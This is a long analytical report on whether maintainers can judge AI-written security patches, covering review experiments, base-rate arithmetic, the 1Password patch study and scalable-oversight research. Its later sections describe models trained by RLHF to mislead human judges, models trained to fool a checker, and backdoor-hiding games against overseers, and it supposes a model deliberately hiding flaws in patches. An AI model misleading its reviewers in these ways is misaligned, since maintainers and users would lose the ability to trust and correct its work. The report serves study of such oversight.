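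Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten professional developers and surveyed 182 people, most of whom reviewed code at least several times a week. The respondents said their main challenges when reviewing for security were a lack of training and a lack of security knowledge.

Security knowledge probably helps reviewers by giving them specific things to look for. This would explain why people found SQL injection so much more often than the unchecked number, and why a general checklist didn't help those who already had security in mind. If so, specialists are not interchangeable, and an expert in web applications may be little better than an ordinary developer at judging a patch to a memory allocator.

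### Familiarity with the codebase

None of these experiments can show how much knowing the program helps a reviewer. In both of their studies, Braz and colleagues wrote new code so that no participant would have the advantage of having seen it before. Iannone and colleagues used real projects but gave participants only the affected parts of the code, and participants could not browse the rest or run the tests. These choices were sensible for a fair comparison, but they excluded the knowledge that distinguishes a maintainer from any other competent developer.

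Some participants' explanations show what information they lacked. One person who overlooked the outdated algorithm had expected that "this could be configured in another part of the software." In a real project, a maintainer would know whether it could, and a newcomer could at least search the code. Others had assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment, and a maintainer would also know whether that was true.

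Code review records from Chromium OS, the open-source basis of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks, give an indirect hint about how reviewers' experience affects detection. Researchers compared 516 reviews that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect if they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's work, and less likely if they had done more reviews in total. Shared history might help because a reviewer learns what an author tends to get wrong, but it could also mean that both know that part of the program. The most prolific reviewers may have missed more because they were busy or received the hardest changes.

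Familiarity with the project probably matters most for unwritten rules like the one about the export tool, which general security knowledge would not reveal. A sophisticated fix may need both a specialist and a maintainer, which would take up two people's time. This is still an inference, but it would be fairly easy to test by giving the same patches to a project's maintainers and to equally skilled developers from elsewhere.

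### How a patch's origin sways reviewers

Reviewers also respond to information unrelated to whether a patch is correct. After the Amsterdam students had judged the patches, the researchers told them which ones came from a tool designed for security. This was true for one group, but for the other the researchers had given the security label to an ordinary repair tool. Both groups then shifted their judgments towards the patches with the security label, whether or not those patches were correct.

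The true label led to many errors, because the real security tool had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Participants who received accurate information switched from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. The researchers attribute these switches to authority bias, a tendency to defer to a source that seems expert.

Iannone and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction. After each choice, they told participants that a person had written one of the two patches and a language model the other, although models had written both. Participants switched away from the patch they had chosen in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when they believed a model had written it, compared with 12 of 186 (6%) when they believed a person had. The patches had not changed, so the label seems to have caused the difference.

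The students accounted for all of the difference between the two labels. They switched in 19% of cases when the label named a model and 6% when it named a person, while the professionals switched twice in 28 cases under each label. The professional sample is too small to show whether expertise protects people from this bias. Even if professionals switched at the students' 19% rate when the label named a model, two or fewer switches in 28 independent choices would occur about 8% of the time.

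The results of the two experiments are compatible because "security tool" sounds more authoritative than "language model", especially to a student in 2025. A label such as "found and fixed by a frontier security model" might now produce deference instead of suspicion. Suspicion would raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, while deference would lower both. Projects could avoid these effects by hiding the author's identity until the reviewer has made a first judgement. However, a model's style may reveal that it wrote the fix, and a maintainer may reasonably want to know whom to ask about the code.

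### Applying these results to harder fixes

The material in these experiments is very different from a sophisticated AI patch in 2026. The changes in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues were 137 to 160 lines long, and the patches that Iannone and colleagues used added or removed 18 to 83 lines, each within a single file. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are several generations old, and the Amsterdam tools are older still. Almost none of the participants maintained the software they reviewed.

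Several findings suggest that reviewers would catch a smaller share of wrong fixes when the patches are harder. In the 2021 experiment, the success rate fell from 65% to 21% when the flaw was less familiar, even though the code was about the same length and everything needed to find the flaw was on the screen. Chromium OS reviewers were less likely to catch a security defect when a change touched more directories. A fix spread over several parts of a program is likely to involve both an unfamiliar flaw and changes to several directories.

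The kinds of mistakes in AI-written fixes may also be changing. The worst of the AI pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues scanned contained 109 new alerts, and the maintainers rejected it. The median among those with any alerts was three. Conspicuously bad patches are easy to reject, and better models should produce fewer of them. The remaining wrong patches could be harder to recognise because their faults are the ones that both the model and its tests missed.

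On the other hand, real reviewers can run the program, question the author and return to a patch the next day, which the participants could not do. Participants in the experiment by Iannone and colleagues took 68 minutes on average to judge eight patches and fill in a long questionnaire, which leaves less than nine minutes per patch. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the logged password, although they may have spent some of that extra time writing up what they had found.

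These experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that quick reviews by people who don't know the program would catch most wrong patches. They are much weaker evidence about a maintainer who spends half a day on a patch with a security specialist's help. As patches get harder, expertise could help more, because only experts would have the necessary context, or less, because the patches would be too difficult for everyone.

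### How many wrong fixes reach the program

A catch rate says little on its own about the quality of what a project merges. That also depends on how many of the incoming patches are wrong and how many correct ones the reviewer turns away. If w is the share of patches that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, then

wrong merges ÷ correct merges = w(1 − c) ÷ [(1 − w)(1 − f)]

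In a hypothetical example, a project receives 1,000 AI patches, of which 40% are wrong. Its reviewers catch 70% of the wrong patches and mistakenly reject 10% of the correct ones. They merge 120 wrong patches and 540 correct ones, so about 18% of the merged fixes are wrong.

Suppose a better model halves the share of wrong patches to 20%. With the same reviewers, about 8% of merged fixes would be wrong. If the project instead let its reviewers become less careful, their catch rate could fall from 70% to 20% before merged fixes were wrong as often as with the old model.

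| Patches received | Share wrong | Catch rate | Wrong fixes merged | Correct fixes merged | Wrong share of merged fixes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 40% | 70% | 120 | 540 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 70% | 60 | 720 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 160 | 720 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20% | 1,600 | 7,200 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 70% | 600 | 7,200 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 94% | 120 | 7,200 | 2% |

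The last three rows show what happens if the better model also writes ten times as many patches. With the less careful reviewers, wrong merges rise from the original 120 to 1,600, although the typical merged fix is no worse than before. Even reviewers who still caught 70% of wrong fixes would merge 600 of them. To keep the number at 120, they would have to catch 94% while reviewing ten times as many patches.

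The share of fixes that are wrong matters more to someone deciding whether to install a particular fix, while the number of wrong fixes matters more to an attacker looking for flaws to exploit. The number can exaggerate the harm, because a wrong fix may leave an old flaw in place without adding a new one. Even such a fix has probably closed the bug report, though, so people may stop looking for the flaw.

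By the same formula, if the Amsterdam students, who caught 89% of wrong fixes, reviewed the original 1,000 patches and merged only those they labeled correct, about 23% of the merged fixes would be wrong. The figure was 18% for the invented reviewers, who caught only 70%. The students would let fewer wrong patches through, but they would also reject so many correct ones that the wrong patches would make up a larger share of what they merged.

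### Whether rare errors make reviewers less careful

The calculation so far treats the catch rate and the share of wrong patches as independent, but people who rarely see an error may stop looking hard for one. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching simulated baggage images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

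Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported that radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms mixed into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists who read the same set in a laboratory, where half of the mammograms showed cancer, missed about 12%. This seems to be partly because people who expect to find nothing demand stronger evidence before they report something and stop searching sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms, so a code reviewer with the same habit would have a lower catch rate and a lower false rejection rate.

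Nobody appears to have tested this effect directly on code review. Searching an image takes seconds, whereas reviewing a patch involves reasoning about what a program will do. The nearest evidence is a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, in which 20 of the 80 people who had missed a vulnerability found it after being warned that the code contained one. The warning made them certain there was a flaw, which seems to have changed how they searched. But they also had a second chance to read the code, and the experiment had no group that took a second look without a warning.

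If code reviewers did behave like the baggage searchers, they would still miss fewer wrong fixes in total as errors became rarer, provided the number of patches stayed the same. The volunteers missed an average of 3.5 tools per 100 images when tools were common and 0.3 when they were rare, almost a twelvefold reduction. Reviewing twelve times as many patches would cancel that reduction. Wrong patches are far from rare in 2026, as the PatchBench results show. The tendency to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare should become more of a concern as models improve and maintainers get used to patches that are nearly always right.

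Airports counter the effect by inserting images of fake weapons among the real bags that screeners inspect. A software project could do the same by adding a few patches it knows are wrong to the review queue, with a safeguard to keep them out of the program. This would give reviewers regular practice and let the project measure its catch rate. But it would take scarce review time, and the maintainers would have to agree to it in advance. In 2021, Linux kernel maintainers banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after learning that researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed patches without asking.

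## Whether people can judge a fix they could not have written

The patches in the experiments on expertise were short, and many of the people who judged them could have written something similar. As models take on larger repairs, reviewers will more often receive fixes they could not have written. For many problems in software security, checking an answer takes less skill than finding it, and people who expect review to survive this change usually give that as their reason. But many other security problems take at least as much skill to check as to solve.

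### The argument from puzzles to AI supervision

The argument has four premises:

1. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve.
2. Much of the work that people want AI to do is of this kind.
3. A supervisor needs only enough skill to check the work, which can be less than it takes to do it.
4. When a piece of work is too big to check as a whole, an AI can point out possible faults and a person can check each one.

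If all four hold, people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers call the methods for doing this scalable oversight.

Sudoku is a standard example of the first premise. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, points out that solving a sudoku means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea in the class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every case where the answer is yes has a short piece of evidence, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. In symbols, the answer for a case x is yes exactly when

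there is a w with |w| ≤ p(|x|) and V(x, w) = 1

Here V is the checking program. Its running time and the maximum length p of the witness w grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. For sudoku, x is the unfinished grid and w is the finished one. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

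The second premise extends this from puzzles to ordinary work. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly tell whether it works. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, defends the fourth premise in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike says that people are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but that if a second model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

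Applied to security, the argument implies that a maintainer who could not have written a patch can still judge whether to merge it. The claim about puzzles is not in dispute, but the second premise is doubtful because a patch may come with nothing a reviewer can check as easily as a finished sudoku grid.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the inference from NP to work in general in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP consists, by definition, of problems whose answers are easy to check, so the fact that checking is easier than solving within NP is little evidence about other work. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning it eventually finishes. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello", but no method can determine whether a program halts for every possible program.

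One reply to Wentworth gives an example from arithmetic. Multiplying the primes 83 and 97 to get 8,051 is easy, but someone who receives only 8,051 must search for the factors to confirm that it is the product of two primes. Supplying the factors as a witness makes the same number easy to check, since one multiplication is almost enough to confirm the claim. With 1,000-digit primes, checking the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible, according to the mathematician Cook (2024) in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*.

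Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied that Wentworth's example depends on awkward cases, which a supervisor can refuse. A supervisor who asks for a program that halts and gets a baffling one can request a simpler program. Wentworth answered that this fails when the producer is, in effect, searching for work that fools the checker, because the supervisor won't recognise which work to reject. In security, Wentworth argued, writing a secure program takes less effort than confirming that a given program has no holes.

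Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. But he argued that people will be able to use AI to produce claims that code has a security problem, and that such claims, when correct, are usually easy to verify. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another commenter objected that an AI that keeps pointing out problems for people to fix never gives them a reason to believe that no problems are left.

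Wentworth also argued that a lack of known counterexamples means little, because people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle for them to verify. Christiano replied that software lets people settle such disputes by running the attack. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement about AI comes from their different views on how easy it is to verify solutions.

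Christiano and Wentworth are each right about a different kind of security claim. Christiano's examples are claims that a flaw exists, which a demonstration can prove. A reviewer who approves a patch is instead accepting a claim that no flaw exists, as in Wentworth's examples.

### Why a finding is easier to verify than a fix

Let P be the original program and P′ the patched one. Someone who reports a vulnerability and someone who proposes a fix make these claims:

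- Finding: there is an input x that makes P break a security guarantee.
- Fix: there is no input x that makes P′ break a security guarantee, and every legitimate input still gives the intended result.

In the display-name example, one 200-byte name proves the finding, but testing could prove the fix only by covering every input. There are 256¹⁶ names of exactly 16 bytes alone, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. If a tester instead tries a million randomly chosen inputs and all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about three in a million inputs of that kind fail. That might be reassuring about accidents, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random and needs only one that fails.

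Understanding the code lets people trust a handful of tests. A reviewer who reads `set_name` can see that the copy depends on the name's length and not on which letters it contains. The copy therefore treats all 16-byte names alike, and two tests, at 16 and 17 bytes, stand in for a vast number of others. But this inference can fail if the reviewer's understanding is incomplete. The old export tool stops reading at a zero byte, so the contents of a 16-byte name matter after all. A reviewer who doesn't know about the tool would run the same two tests, see the expected results and approve a faulty patch.

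The difference between the two kinds of claim affects every decision that a maintainer makes:

| Decision | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Accept a report as a real bug | One input that triggers the bug |
| Dismiss a report as false | Good reason to think that no input triggers it |
| Reject a patch as wrong | One input that still gets through or breaks a feature |
| Accept a patch as correct | Good reason to think that no such input exists |

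Dismissing a false report can be as hard as approving a patch, which is one reason for projects to require a working proof of concept with each report. A maintainer can then confirm most findings by running the proof of concept, although judging severity still takes thought. No equally simple demonstration can show that a patch is correct. The closest equivalent is a mathematical proof, which covers only what the specification states.

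A wrong patch can be easy to expose once someone has found a way around it. When a patch blocks the original exploit, the repair system in *P2Patch* (2026) looks for another input that triggers the same vulnerability in the patched program, and runs each candidate to confirm that it works. In 41% of runs, the system produced a patch that passed the test against the original exploit but later failed against another.

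An automated repair system described in *PatchIsland* (2026) had similar trouble in a competition, where the organisers confirmed 31 of its 42 patches as correct. It got 27 of 28 patches right for vulnerabilities that the organisers had intended competitors to find, but only four of 14 for other vulnerabilities that turned up. The remaining ten were merely plausible. In shadowsocks-libev, one of the competition's programs, the proof of concept triggered a vulnerability in one branch of the code but did not reach vulnerabilities in two nearby branches. Rerunning it would not show whether a patch had fixed those two, so an incomplete patch could seem correct.

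*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers found AI tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug behind it. The benchmarks used to compare these tools often don't distinguish between the two, the researchers found.

### What 1Password tested

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the 1Password study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, concerns complex fixes, which should be the hardest to judge. It covers six serious vulnerabilities in open-source software: the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI (which adds AI features to Java programs) and Google's coding tool Gemini CLI.

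All six vulnerabilities became public between late March and mid-May 2026, shortly before the study began. Hoodlet told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that the study used recent vulnerabilities because models' training data often contains the solutions to older ones, which weakens tests based on them.

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the patches by making a single attempt, revising the patch with the help of a validator, or exploring freely. For each vulnerability, the researchers wrote nine prompts that differed in style and accuracy. Each model tried every combination of method and prompt 20 times, producing 540 patches per vulnerability. The two models produced 6,480 patches in all. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the project's published fix, leaving 6,080.

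| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---:|
| Closed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Closed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The patches in the middle row are hard for a reviewer to judge because they may pass every security test. Some rejected valid input along with malicious input, and others subtly changed how the program interpreted expressions. Press coverage sometimes blurred the categories. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reports that 47% of patches fully fixed the flaw without causing new problems, but that figure seems to combine the top two rows.

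1Password reports that 31% of a model's patches were clean when the researchers gave it only carefully checked guidance. The share fell to 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause of the flaw or the direction of the fix. The person who directs a model therefore affects the patch before anyone reviews it, and someone who misunderstands the flaw may well make the same mistake in the prompt and again when judging the result.

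Spring AI shows what a hard patch looks like to a reviewer. The vulnerable code passed user text to an expression evaluator, which runs text as a small program. Both models often escaped certain characters, marking them so that the evaluator would treat them as ordinary text. A correct fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that cannot do anything dangerous.

To approve the escaping patch, a reviewer has to be sure that no other combination of characters gets through, which takes detailed knowledge of the evaluator's language. Approving the restricted evaluator takes less of that knowledge. The reviewer has to confirm that the replacement is safe, that no route still leads to the old evaluator, and that legitimate expressions still work, but none of this requires imagining every malicious input. The better fix is also easier to check for security, even though replacing a component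 can look riskier.

1Password calls patches that rely on escaping fragile, because they block a path to the dangerous component but leave the component in place. More than a third of the patches that closed a vulnerability were fragile. On its research page, 1Password reports that 17% of all the AI patches fixed the vulnerability robustly, which is about what remains when a third of the 26% that were clean are excluded. In eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, Hoodlet describes the figure as 17% of the clean patches, but that would be only about 4% of all the patches, which does not fit the other numbers.

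### Whether reviewing a fix takes as much understanding as writing one

Mierczuk and colleagues think that reviewing a complex fix often takes at least as much understanding as writing one. They expect people who audit AI patches to spend most of their time rejecting them.

A short calculation shows what is at stake. Let r be the hours an expert needs to review one patch, g the hours the same expert would need to write a correct one, and p the share of AI patches that are correct. An expert who reviews patches until one passes will look at 1/p of them on average. The AI saves the expert time only if

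r/p < g, or equivalently r/g < p

If 26% of patches are clean, review has to take less than about a quarter as long as writing to save time. At the 59% that the best system achieved on PatchBench, it can take nearly three-fifths as long. If Mierczuk and colleagues are right that reviewing a patch often takes almost as long as writing one, neither rate is high enough. But the formula overestimates review time because it counts a full review for every patch. Most of the effort goes into understanding the flaw, so a reviewer who has judged one patch can judge the next one for the same flaw much faster.

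The claim is plausible for security fixes because writing the code is seldom the hard part. A developer who knows every route to the overflow, and knows about the export tool, can write the corrected `set_name` in a few minutes. Reviewing somebody else's version requires the same knowledge and can require more, because an author can choose a simple approach that stays within familiar code, while a reviewer has to follow whatever approach the model chose. Wentworth makes the same point about halting programs.

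But the claim seems too strong as a general rule. It applies to approving a correct patch with confidence, and most of the patches in the study were wrong. A reviewer can reject a wrong patch after finding one bypass, without knowing the right fix. Reviewers can also recognise a good solution that they would not have thought of. A reviewer who had never heard of Spring's restricted evaluator might still be able to confirm, from its documentation and a few tests, that it does what the patch needs.

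The claim also comes from the researchers' experience, not a measurement. Testing it would require timing two groups of comparable experts, one writing fixes and the other reviewing them, and checking how often each group was right.

### Problems with the study

The published criticisms of the study concern both the conditions the models worked under and how the researchers graded the results. Trail of Bits made the main objections to those conditions in a September review by Naik, which Wheeler summarises. It objected to the misleading prompts and the default reasoning settings. 1Password says it wanted to reproduce the limits developers plausibly work under, including wrong information, but it now accepts that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do.

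In Naik's study, 86% of patches blocked the supplied exploit, which is an upper bound on the share that were correct. Every correct patch blocks that exploit, but so can a patch that leaves another route open or breaks a feature. *P2Patch* suggests that the gap can be large. If second exploits defeated Naik's patches as often as they defeated those in *P2Patch*, the 86% would shrink to about half, before anyone checked whether the program still behaved properly. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different systems and vulnerabilities.

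The grading is also a problem, because the models under test did most of it. Mierczuk and colleagues explain that the model that wrote a patch graded it in a fresh session, the other model also graded it, and the reported results average the two grades. People reviewed the cases where the models disagreed, so they would not see a patch that both models had wrongly passed.

The fiercest criticism, Davi Ottenheimer's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), accuses the company of publishing figures it knew to be wrong. That accusation goes well beyond the evidence, but the post points out important details in the paper, including that the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Some of the mismatches may have been minor, since there were five possible grades.

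The Linux vulnerability, Copy Fail, provides a clearer test. The graders judged patches against the kernel maintainers' fix, which contained an off-by-one error that the maintainers later corrected. According to Ottenheimer, 248 of the 783 AI patches for Copy Fail reproduced the error, and the graders caught it in 24 of those, or about 10%. In Chrome, around 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the vulnerability elsewhere, and the graders passed many of those as clean.

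These mistakes suggest that the true share of clean patches was below 26% in at least part of the study, while Naik's objections suggest that a better setup would have raised it. Both criticisms can be right, so 26% is a rough estimate for two models, mostly at default settings, on six difficult vulnerabilities. Newer models may do considerably better. CyberScoop notes that the study did not include Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which their makers describe as much stronger at security work.

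The Copy Fail episode may be better evidence about judging patches than about writing them. The researchers found the 248 faulty patches by comparing each rewritten function with the maintainers' corrected version. A maintainer reviewing a patch for a new vulnerability has no corrected version to compare it with.

Ottenheimer also complains that the study has no human baseline, so nobody can tell whether 26% is worse than people would have managed. For two of the programs discussed in the paper, the maintainers' own first fix was also defective. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but other research confirms that people make such mistakes. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines only open-source vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch, so it cannot show how often a first attempt fails. Some first patches were incomplete, and in one case the complete fix came 18 days late.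 Others introduced new defects. The first patch for a 2018 vulnerability added a check on device names that created a new hole, and a later patch had to correct the check and close the hole.

A fair comparison would give people the same six vulnerabilities, the same information and a similar amount of time. It is also unknown how many of the wrong AI patches a competent reviewer would have caught, and that matters more for judging whether review works. 1Password has published all 6,480 patches, so researchers could measure this by giving a sample to reviewers who had never seen the official fixes.

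*FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) also criticises the paper's scholarship, including arithmetic errors and the use of "peer review" for comments from three people in the industry. It points out that Trail of Bits, the most recent former employer of all three researchers, was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a patching programme that the paper criticises. Both sides therefore have interests in the dispute. 1Password revised the paper on 26 October, and by December *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026) was citing it under a title that refers only to complex, novel vulnerabilities.

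### Experiments with judges who know less than the model

Research on scalable oversight tests whether people can judge work beyond their own ability, though seldom with security patches. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a method called sandwiching, in which the model is better at the task than the people supervising it but worse than experts, so the researchers know the right answers. Participants answered multiple-choice questions in fields they did not know, and questions about long passages they had little time to read. They could consult a chat model they knew was unreliable. With its help they did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

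This early result showed that people can get good answers from a system they can't fully trust. It was an easy case in some ways, because participants only had to choose from a short list of answers and nobody had trained the model to win their approval in that task.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. People approved more of the answers after RLHF, but the models had not become better at the tasks. In programming, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and its wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests people thought to write.

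Nobody had asked those models to mislead anyone, but training produced the kind of pressure against the checker that Wentworth had described, because a wrong answer that looks right gets the same reward as a right one. A patch-writing model could learn the same behavior if its developers rewarded it whenever maintainers merged its patches or the patches passed a fixed set of tests. The participants had only minutes, though, and a maintainer with half a day and a test machine would be harder to fool.

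How easily people can check an AI's work also depends partly on what its developers reward in training. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. When they then trained it to write correct solutions that a much smaller model could verify, people working under time limits became more accurate at judging these solutions as the training went on. The researchers also trained a version of the model to write wrong solutions that would fool the smaller model, and people became worse at judging those.

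Joshua Engels and colleagues proposed a way to predict when supervision fails in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treat it as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system, and give each side an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. If O is the overseer's rating at the task and A is the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((A − O)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to 24% if the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and to 9% if it is rated 400 points lower. Each side's rating at a task rises with its general capability, but only between a floor, where it cannot do the task at all, and a ceiling, where greater capability no longer helps. If a task is simple enough for both sides to reach their ceilings, the opponent gains no further advantage by becoming more capable.

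The researchers fitted this model to four games played between AI systems, including one in which a system hides a backdoor in code and the overseer tries to find it. They also considered chains of overseers in which each one supervises a slightly stronger system. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general capability, the best such chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 10.0% in the backdoor game.

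### What carries over to security patches

The backdoor result is the closest to patch review, and it is worrying because people's skill stays roughly constant while models improve. But it involves an opponent trying to hide something. Most wrong patches are accidental, and a model that gets better at programming should make fewer of them. The effect on users depends on whether mistakes become rarer faster than they become harder to see.

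In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 40% were wrong, and reviewers who caught 70% of those let 120 through. A much better model might be wrong only 4% of the time, but with mistakes so subtle that reviewers catch only 10% of them. Users would be much better off, because only 36 wrong patches would get through. But reviewers would stop only four wrong patches, compared with 280 in the first case. Review that misses 90% of wrong patches would offer very little protection if the model ever deliberately hid a flaw in a patch.

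A single rating also leaves out maintainers' knowledge of their own projects. A model may be far better than a maintainer at writing C and still not know that customers depend on an old export tool. A maintainer who could not have written the patch may be the only one who can see what is wrong with it. The oversight experiments mostly used questions with one right answer that did not depend on such local knowledge, so they may underestimate how well maintainers can review patches to their own projects. They are probably a better guide to how well outside reviewers would do.

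Maintainers can also refuse work that they cannot check, as Christiano suggested. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that many websites don't let users post raw HTML, because it is hard to verify that it is harmless, and instead accept a simpler format that can't express anything dangerous. A project could similarly prefer a restricted component to a clever filter, and send back any change that its maintainers cannot follow. Sending a change back causes much less delay than it would with a human contributor, because models can produce another version in minutes.

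This policy raises the false rejection rate, since some of the patches sent back will be correct. Some vulnerabilities also have no simple fix. All six in the 1Password study required changes to several parts of a program, even when the people who knew it best wrote the fix. A maintainer who can't follow any version of such a patch has to find someone who can, leave the vulnerability open, or merge the patch on evidence they can only partly interpret.

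## How far tests, AI reviewers and proofs can extend human judgement

A maintainer who can only partly follow a patch has to rely on automated checks. The quickest is replaying the proof of concept, which takes seconds but rules out only that attack. The most demanding is a mathematical proof, which covers every possible input, but only for the property somebody wrote down. Intermediate checks include the project's own tests, searches for new attacks, comparisons of the program before and after the patch, and review by a second AI model. How much expert time these checks save depends on which wrong patches they let through.

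### Replaying the attack and running the tests

If a proof-of-concept exploit works before the patch and fails afterwards, the patch has probably blocked that input. But a failed build or a test timeout can also look like a blocked attack, so the repair system *P2Patch* records such cases as inconclusive and gives the patch no credit for them.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a stricter test. The exploit must work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again after the tester removes the patch. All 23 patches in its trial passed. Passing is good evidence that a patch stopped the exploit, but the one-line patch to `sign_up` would pass too. The paper warns that the result does not measure general correctness.

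*PatchBench* (2026) describes a real case that resembles the `sign_up` patch. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler packed the arguments of some function calls inconsistently. As a result, the part of mruby that runs compiled programs could read beyond the memory it was meant to use. The developers repaired the compiler, but an AI agent instead added a guard to one of several routines that read arguments. Its patch stopped the crash it had been given, but the other routines had no guard, and the compiler still produced malformed code for inputs that did not cause a crash.

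A project's existing regression tests show whether a patch has broken a feature that developers thought to test. They rarely cover the vulnerability itself, since most were written before it was discovered.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) measures how many wrong patches get past both replay and regression tests. The team, based at Georgia Tech, gave ten combinations of coding agent and model the same 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities came from the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each agent had up to three attempts to write a patch that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

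In 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities. In early 2026, the best combinations correctly patched about 45 and the weakest about 36. Among patches that passed every automated check, the share that were correct rose from about 62% in 2025 to about 80% for the best combinations. At that rate, a combination with 45 correct patches would have produced about 56 that passed, 11 of them wrong.

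Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches that had passed by what was wrong with them. Some had more than one fault.

| Fault | Patches | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | A sound check, followed by an early exit that skipped later steps |
| Treated a symptom | 38 | A larger buffer, with the miscalculated length left in place |
| Guard too weak | 28 | A limit on memory requests that still allowed huge ones |
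| Wrong function or type | 15 | A memory operation sized by a number that the attacker controls |
| Wrong kind of protection | 15 | A list of permitted protocols, where the fix was to disable the feature |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect repair |

More thorough tests could catch many of the patches in the first row. The attacker-controlled number is harder to catch because a reviewer has to know where the number comes from and who can change it. Each combination ran only once, and stronger models have come out since February 2026, so the proportions are a better guide to where tests fail than to the current error rate.

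### Searching for another way in

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that starts from the original proof of concept tries variations on it, so it may find a second route to the same flaw. It can still run out of time before reaching such a route, and it can miss flaws that cause no crash. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch may pass replay, regression tests and fuzzing even though an attacker can still reach the flaw by another path.

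AutoPatchBench, a test that Meta published in 2025, gives an early measure of what fuzzing adds. Meta tried several then-current models on 113 fairly simple vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. The models wrote a patch that compiled and stopped the crash for about 60% of the vulnerabilities. Only 5% to 11% had a patch that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and behaved like the developers' own fix.

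For one model, Llama 4 Maverick, security experts then judged every patch that had survived fuzzing:

| Checks passed | Patches left | Correct, according to experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compiles and stops the crash | 73 | Not all judged |
| Also survives fuzzing | 44 | 5 |
| Also behaves like the developers' fix | 12 | 5 |

Fuzzing removed 29 patches, but 39 of the 44 that remained were wrong. Comparing the remaining patches with the developers' fix then removed 32 of the 39 wrong ones and kept all five correct ones. Meta's patch generator was deliberately basic and could change only one function, so we can infer little about 2026 systems from these error rates. But the results show that ten minutes of fuzzing without a crash can be weak evidence that a patch is correct.

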